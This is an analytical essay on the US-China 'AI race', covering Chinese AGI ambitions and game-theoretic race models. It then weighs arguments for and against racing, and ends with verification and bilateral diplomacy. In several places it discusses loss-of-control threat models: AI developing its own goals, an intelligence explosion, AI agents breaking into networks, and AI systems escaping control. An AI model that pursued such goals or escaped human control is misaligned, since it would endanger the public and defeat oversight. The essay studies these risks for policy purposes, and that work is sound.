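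Alibaba is a more conventional company, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has been just as ambitious. In February 2025 he called AGI the company's main goal. By that autumn he was predicting that AI would advance from AGI to superintelligence "capable of self-iteration and continuous evolution" (quoted in NBC News, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*). He said it would help cure diseases, find cleaner energy and make interstellar travel possible. Those remarks did not mention dominating other countries. Alibaba sells the cloud computing that such projects need, so Wu has the same commercial reason as his American counterparts to make bold predictions.

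The talk became more specific in 2026. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. In November, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considered self-improvement a very plain idea. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

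Specialists disagree about how much this changes. Thompson concludes that confidence that China is not focused on AGI "is weakening". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who describes himself as an outlier, thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most people believe. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American safety and security work. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. China has plenty of robot factories and too few chips, so the researchers' view may be a sincere scientific judgment, a convenient one, or both.

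Chinese models have also come close to the best American ones. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, a Chinese essay on the state of AI, Zhou Li (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth among 189 models tested by Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek and Zhipu followed with strong models. Zhou writes of an escalating "model race" and of countries struggling to seize the commanding heights of the future. So Ó hÉigeartaigh overstates his case if he means that only Americans talk about an AI race. But Zhou describes competition over performance, price and industry, and does not predict that one country will dominate the rest.

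All three companies published their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run the models. It would be odd for Beijing to allow this, since the Pentagon can download them too, if it thought they were steps toward permanent supremacy. China's draft export controls on AI may be a sign that it is becoming slightly less relaxed about sharing the technology.

Party publications have begun to discuss superintelligence too, mostly as a danger. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should be the top priority. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet,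 according to jacquesthibs, who adds that the article may reflect only the journal's view and doesn't call for slowing down. It is hard to say where such ideas will lead, since belief in superintelligence in the United States led some people to want to stop its development and others to want to build it first.

### What Beijing could be hiding

Rendall and colleagues say that China is not obviously behaving as if it were racing to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because the original Manhattan Project was secret, and a government that planned to overtake the United States would not put the plan in a policy document. Doshi made the same objection to Kang and colleagues' reading of Chinese speeches.

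Computing power is harder to hide than intentions, however. Outsiders can estimate it from satellite images and chip production, as Epoch AI did for Huawei. A secret project big enough to overtake the leading American companies would need a large share of Huawei's chips, which are already scarce. A smaller programme could escape notice, and it might matter if a better method needed much less computing power, which outsiders have little chance of ruling out.

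The best argument for the race narrative relies more on what China could do than on what Beijing wants now. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an American report on how the United States might build superintelligence securely, calls China an aggressive adversary with the talent, the energy supply and, for now, the chips to be a "genuine competitor". If Beijing decided to pursue superintelligence, it could move quickly because Chinese companies would already have the researchers and the models. This is a good reason to watch China closely and to protect American laboratories from spies, but a weaker reason to act as though Beijing had already decided, particularly if American actions could influence the decision.

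As of December 2026, the evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, and that the Chinese state tolerates this but is not leading a race to superintelligence. That judgment could be out of date within a year.

### Four contests with one name

People who say "the AI race" may mean any of four contests, which have different competitors.

| Contest | Main competitors | What a lead would bring |
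|---|---|---|
| AGI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American companies, followed by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba | The most capable AI, for months or perhaps permanently |
| Adoption across the economy | Businesses and public services in each country, with government support | Faster growth at home |
| Military use | The Pentagon and the PLA | An advantage in war |
| Market share abroad | American chip and AI companies, and Chinese ones led by Huawei and the developers of open models | Revenue, and foreign customers who depend on one's technology |

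Kyle Chan argues in his Brookings article, *China is running multiple AI races*, that Chinese developers are racing along different lines from Americans, and Liu quotes him as naming efficiency, adoption and physical integration. China gives adoption the highest priority, but adoption is hardly a race. If Chinese hospitals use AI well, American hospitals lose nothing. China may gain relative power if its economy grows faster, but that is true of any useful technology. Claims about who is ahead are also shaky. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) says China is outpacing the United States in applications and cites China's share of over 70% of the world's AI patent filings, but a filing does not show that anyone uses the invention.

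The military contest between the two governments is real, and it would exist even if nobody had heard of AGI. Work's battle networks and the PLA's drone swarms need AI much less capable than superintelligence.

Some Chinese writers are as open as any American about competing for foreign markets. The scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, compares China's open models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", because they win over foreign developers and poorer countries before challenging the United States itself. Slashdot's *Is China Quickly Eroding America's Lead in the Global AI Race?* quotes a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that banks and universities on several continents were turning to Chinese models, and that Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil company, had installed DeepSeek's. The Trump administration responded with a campaign to export what it calls the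 American AI technology stack, which Phenomenal World describes as chips, data storage and AI models.

A policy that helps in one of these contests may do harm in another. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* notes that a government preparing for war with AI weapons would restrict access to its best systems, even in third countries. A government that wants economic supremacy has more reason to sell to those countries. Washington has tried to do both since 2025, which partly explains its erratic chip policy. Rendall and colleagues see the looser controls on the H200 chip as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing to AGI either.

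Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI as a justification. The history of the companies largely supports this. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google hurried to announce a rival chatbot because of OpenAI, not any Chinese product. The Chinese company Baidu announced its own a day after Google. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The American companies compete for the same customers, researchers and capital, and they would keep doing so if China stopped competing.

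But that description was more accurate in 2025 than it is in late 2026. Chinese developers are now only months behind, partly because they train on American models, and they offer their own models at a small fraction of the American price. An American company that gets ahead therefore has less time to earn back what it spent and must release its next model sooner. Chinese companies can speed up the race this way even if the Chinese government never decides to join it.

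## Can believing in an AI race bring one about?

The Chinese government could still decide to race for superintelligence, and some critics of the race narrative fear that American talk of a race will persuade it to. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that the case for racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simple game shows when that could happen.

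### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how much each government values the result.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 each | United States 0, China 3 |
| United States races | United States 3, China 0 | 2 each |

This is an assurance game. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Let p be the probability American officials assign to China holding back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above 2/3.

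If American officials put p at 0.8, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they hold back. If a mistaken report of a secret Chinese project then lowers their estimate to 0.5, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so they race. Chinese officials, who had no such project, see this and race too, because 2 is better than 0. The Americans can then point to the Chinese effort as proof that the report was right. Both governments end up with 2 when they could have had 4, because acting on a false belief made it true, as Merton described.

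The result changes if a country racing alone gets 5 instead of 3. If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States at every value of p. In this game, a prisoner's dilemma, the mistaken report makes no difference because the United States would have raced anyway. The claim that belief in a race can fulfil itself therefore requires the payoffs of the first game.

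The race narrative also includes the belief that the winner will dominate the loser for good. An official who accepts this may value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, and would then race even if China were sure to hold back. If the belief is mistaken, it would still have caused the race, but it would not be self-fulfilling, because believing in lasting dominance doesn't make it possible. To avoid such a race, officials would have to change their minds about what winning brings, and better intelligence about Chinese intentions would not help.

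### Which game is it?

The formal models of an AI race differ on which of these games the two countries are in, mostly because they assume different levels of danger from racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries is certain to build AGI. Each chooses a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. Each has an even chance of being first if both choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from misuse, war and loss of control.

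A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is an assurance game, so the title states only half of the result. Suppose A is 100, B is 40, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The gain is then 12. If the shared loss is 10, both countries race whatever they believe about each other. If it is 15, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do the same. If it is 60, that threshold falls to 20%.

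The model assumes that both countries face the full danger as soon as one accelerates, which makes it pointless to hold back when the rival races. In reality, two reckless projects might be more dangerous than one. If so, holding back would have some value even when the rival raced, and a country would need less trust in its rival to do it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the race narrative's premise that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear power's armed forces. They argue that a system this powerful would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. A rival that expected to be overpowered would have reason to attack before the project was finished. And the few people who controlled the system would have as great an advantage over their own country as over its enemies, which could end democracy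 in the United States. Katzke and Futerman conclude that these dangers make racing much less attractive, and that two governments that understood them would each hold back if they expected the other to.

In their numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Their table reverses these last two values, which doesn't fit their text. With the corrected values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

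In another of their examples, a belief about China determines whether the US builds a superintelligence. American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of one they build and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider as bad as losing control. They therefore build it. If they had put the chance of China building one at 5%, by the same reasoning they would have decided not to.

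Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. They first lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They then lower racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But at this point a country still never does worse by racing, and does better if its rival races. The game becomes an assurance game only at the last step, when they raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to account for the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Their conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being worth more than just avoiding a race, and a sceptic could accept their claims about risk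 but reject that step.

### Hostility, leads and deadlines

The models also show how a hostile relationship could make a race more likely or more dangerous. In an online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher argues that the type of game depends on the chance of losing control and on how bad that would be relative to the benefit of winning. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is an assurance game whenever the chance of losing control is above 10%. The teacher also points out that a greater fear of losing to the rival never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

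This is correct, but a greater fear of losing does raise the amount of trust a country needs in its rival before it should hold back. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20%. If losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad, the figure rises to 62%. Two countries on bad terms could therefore race when two friendly ones with the same technology and estimate of the danger would not. If American policy made defeat by the United States look worse to Chinese leaders, it could have made a race more likely in this way even if neither side was mistaken about the other's plans.

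In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) included hostility in the first well-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A team's "enmity" measures how much it minds another team winning. When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, on a scale where taking every precaution sets a team back by 1. If the second team minds losing as much as it minds disaster, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the second team minds losing only half as much as disaster, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

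*Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's abilities, a result its abstract calls surprising. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while one that doesn't know may stay cautious. This complicates the common advice that the two governments should be more open with each other. Knowing that the other side has agreed to hold back helps, but knowing exactly how close it is may not. A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compares races in which abilities are unknown, private or public.

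A large lead creates a different problem. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. Their model produces four "worlds", depending on the size of the lead and how bad a catastrophe would be. In Safe Harmony both countries pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust both would pause if each were confident that the other would too. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races.

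Suppose the winner takes everything and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. Under their formulas, with little uncertainty about the technology, two evenly matched countries are in an assurance game, and each should pause if it thinks the other is more than about 79% likely to pause. If one country instead has a lead that would let it win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it does better to pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard does better to race because that is its only real chance of winning. If a catastrophe were five times as bad as a safe win is good, both would pause.

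This result is awkward for supporters of a pause, because American restraint could go unmatched even if American officials had judged their own interests correctly. It is more credible because two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". They think it is growing because governments increasingly recognise the danger, but much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

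Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly until one builds AGI, so what they earn along the way counts too. Suppose that in the round when AGI arrives, a country gains 6 more by accelerating alone than by holding back, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma. In each earlier round, though, a country earns 2 more by going carefully. Mutual restraint is then stable as long as the chance that AGI arrives in any given round is below one in four. If officials come to think the chance is higher, they race, even if they have not changed their minds about each other. Predictions that AGI is near could therefore start a race even if they don't mention China. But the example assumes that careful development earns more in the meantime, whereas AI companies usually earn money sooner by releasing models sooner. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path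 to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

The table shows how much trust a country would need in each assurance game. The rows for Katzke and Futerman and for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs from those papers, and the other rows use the illustrative numbers above.

| Model | Assumptions | A country should hold back if the chance that its rival will is above |
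|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Racing alone pays 3 | 67% |
| Abraham and colleagues | Gain from accelerating 12, shared cost 15 | 80% |
| Abraham and colleagues | Gain from accelerating 12, shared cost 60 | 20% |
| Katzke and Futerman | Mutual restraint pays 10, mutual racing 1 | 11% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Mutual restraint pays 5, mutual racing 1 | 33% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | 20% chance of disaster; losing as bad as winning is good | 44% |
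| Roussel and colleagues | Evenly matched countries; catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good | 79% |

Nobody has measured these payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on how their numbers rank the outcomes. The models therefore can't show that the United States and China are in an assurance game, but they do show that the type of game depends heavily on how dangerous officials think racing is. An official who considers loss of control a fantasy is in a prisoner's dilemma, or close to one, so trusting the other side would give that official no reason to hold back.

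All these models except Armstrong's also treat each country as a single decision-maker. But American companies would race one another even without China. For the American government, "racing" mostly means not restraining them, and "holding back" would mean passing laws that the companies and many politicians oppose. A false belief about China can still give the government a reason not to pass those laws, but correcting the belief would not by itself stop the companies.

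### The case for racing

The best arguments for racing start from the premise that superintelligence is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set them out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country with a year's lead could spend six months making its systems safe and still finish first, but with only a week's lead it could hardly pause without falling behind. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead this way and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

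Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar case that year for a democratic lead over authoritarian states. Both men run companies that would compete in the race, but their concern is reasonable, because if superintelligence did allow one government to rule the rest, it would matter a great deal whether voters could remove that government.

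If one country held back, the other might also not follow. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would be extremely unstable because a government that took the dangers seriously would also see how much it could gain by breaking out. A country that fell a few months behind could stay behind for good. Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, argues that deterrence would not work as it does with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, so an attacker has to fear retaliation. Ash says that building superintelligence is the same act as firing it, so the side that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. After a campaign for a ban on superintelligence began in October 2025, a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed to Alibaba's investment of over $53 billion as a sign that China would not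 stop.

Slowing AI development could also delay safety work, because researchers may learn how to control powerful AI mainly by studying it, and such systems may do much of the research themselves. A slower pace would also postpone medical and economic benefits. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes an essay by the political scientist Sarah Kreps on how faster development could make relations between nuclear powers more stable. More capable AI might, for example, help governments avoid the misjudgements that lead to wars.

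Together, these arguments hold even if Chinese leaders are not unusually aggressive, as long as American officials cannot be confident of Chinese restraint and losing would be terrible. China is the laggard in the race, and the laggard in the model by Roussel and colleagues races for ordinary reasons.

### The replies

A lead in AI improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would do this, since it has declared its aim of global dominance in AI but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. The American lead is also only a few months, so the United States could not stop for longer than that and stay ahead. American companies would also have to use their leads over one another for safety.

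Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. But in a race, researchers have less time to study each level of ability before the next one arrives, and competition pulls staff and computing power toward making systems more capable. Researchers would therefore know less about safety when systems reached any given level. This seems right as long as people do most of the safety research. If AI does most of it, the shorter time matters less, but someone still has to trust the AI's results.

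Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner would dominate. People who expect this seem to imagine a level of AI ability at which a country could defeat every rival below it, even one just a level behind. But perhaps a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country that was behind could stay close by distilling the leader's models or stealing them, and AI companies cannot yet keep out the best-equipped government spies. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might open a much wider gap. However, it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no government would have won.

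Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI. They are more cautious about predicting preventive war than Katzke and Futerman are. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another to stop what looks like harmless computer research, particularly while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would grow if one side could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. A race would also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because most of the world's advanced chips come from there.

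The hardest argument to answer is that if one country holds back, its rival might not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to, and that a country's own choice affects what its rival does. The second point is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence for it. So far Beijing has neither copied the American effort to reach AGI nor promised not to. A shortage of chips may explain its restraint as much as any policy that Washington could influence.

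Verification could reduce the need for guesswork. Katzke and Futerman argue that in an assurance game it need not be perfect, as long as each side becomes confident enough that the other will show restraint. In their example, a little more than an 11% chance is enough. Arms control is rare, according to research they cite by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would be manageable for superintelligence, because building it would take huge data centres that satellites can see and that countries could keep separate from their military computers.

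Katzke and Futerman may be too optimistic about detecting a superintelligence project. Analysts can use satellite images to estimate a site's computing power, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, but the images cannot show whether the site is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. The most capable models are also commercial products, which makes a separate superintelligence project harder to identify than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make detection harder still.

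Any agreement would also have to look fair to the country that was behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One lesson comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Aschenbrenner's safety regime would look much the same to Beijing, since it would be negotiated after the United States had won or nearly won. A freeze at present levels would too, since it would leave American companies with far more computing power. Chinese officials who already regard the chip controls as containment could readily see the freeze that way as well.

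Rendall and colleagues prefer to begin with safety research, because no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country that found a way to control superintelligence could likewise publish it without waiting for a treaty or trusting anyone. Publishing would be worthwhile in either game, although a method that made AI safer could also make it more useful to an army. Drawing on nuclear history, Hatz reports that sharing complex safety technology takes close cooperation and a good deal of trust.

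### Talks between the two governments since 2023

If hostility had become so fixed that neither government could trust the other about AI, a race might be unavoidable even in an assurance game. Their diplomacy is a partial test of whether it had. In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Two weeks later Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI.

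Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. That July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

Even so, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want, and the statement included no way to verify compliance. Yoder and Haynes's experiment, in which cooperation that required little sacrifice earned little trust, suggests that the statement should not have reassured either side much. But the two governments had agreed on one of the most dangerous uses of AI only four months after China suspended their arms control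 talks.

The United States and China moved apart again in 2025. In February the United States declined to sign a declaration that China signed at an AI summit in Paris. In July, three days after the Trump administration published its plan for winning the race, China's premier proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

Diplomacy resumed at the highest level in 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Their officials discussed AI in July, and a September summit in Washington produced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. Rendall and colleagues cite reports, published in August, of one such incident, a hacking case that involved OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If AI agents broke into a foreign network, that country's government might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

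The talk of a race and the measures that went with it continued after the Washington summit. That same month, American security agencies made their accusations about distillation, and Trump declared, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" China's draft export controls on AI followed in October, and the American limits on foreign data centres in November.

The two governments can therefore agree on some AI issues despite their hostility. But their agreements do not show that they are in an assurance game. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma would also want to avoid a nuclear war started by software or a fight over a misunderstood accident, and neither the Lima statement nor the incident channel involves developing AI more slowly.

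The channel could still affect the choice between racing and holding back, depending on how the governments use it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries will hold back only if they agree that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first. Honest reports of AI systems escaping control could help bring them to that view. But the reports would also reveal something about how advanced each side's systems were, and in Armstrong's model that kind of knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A government might therefore report as little as it could.
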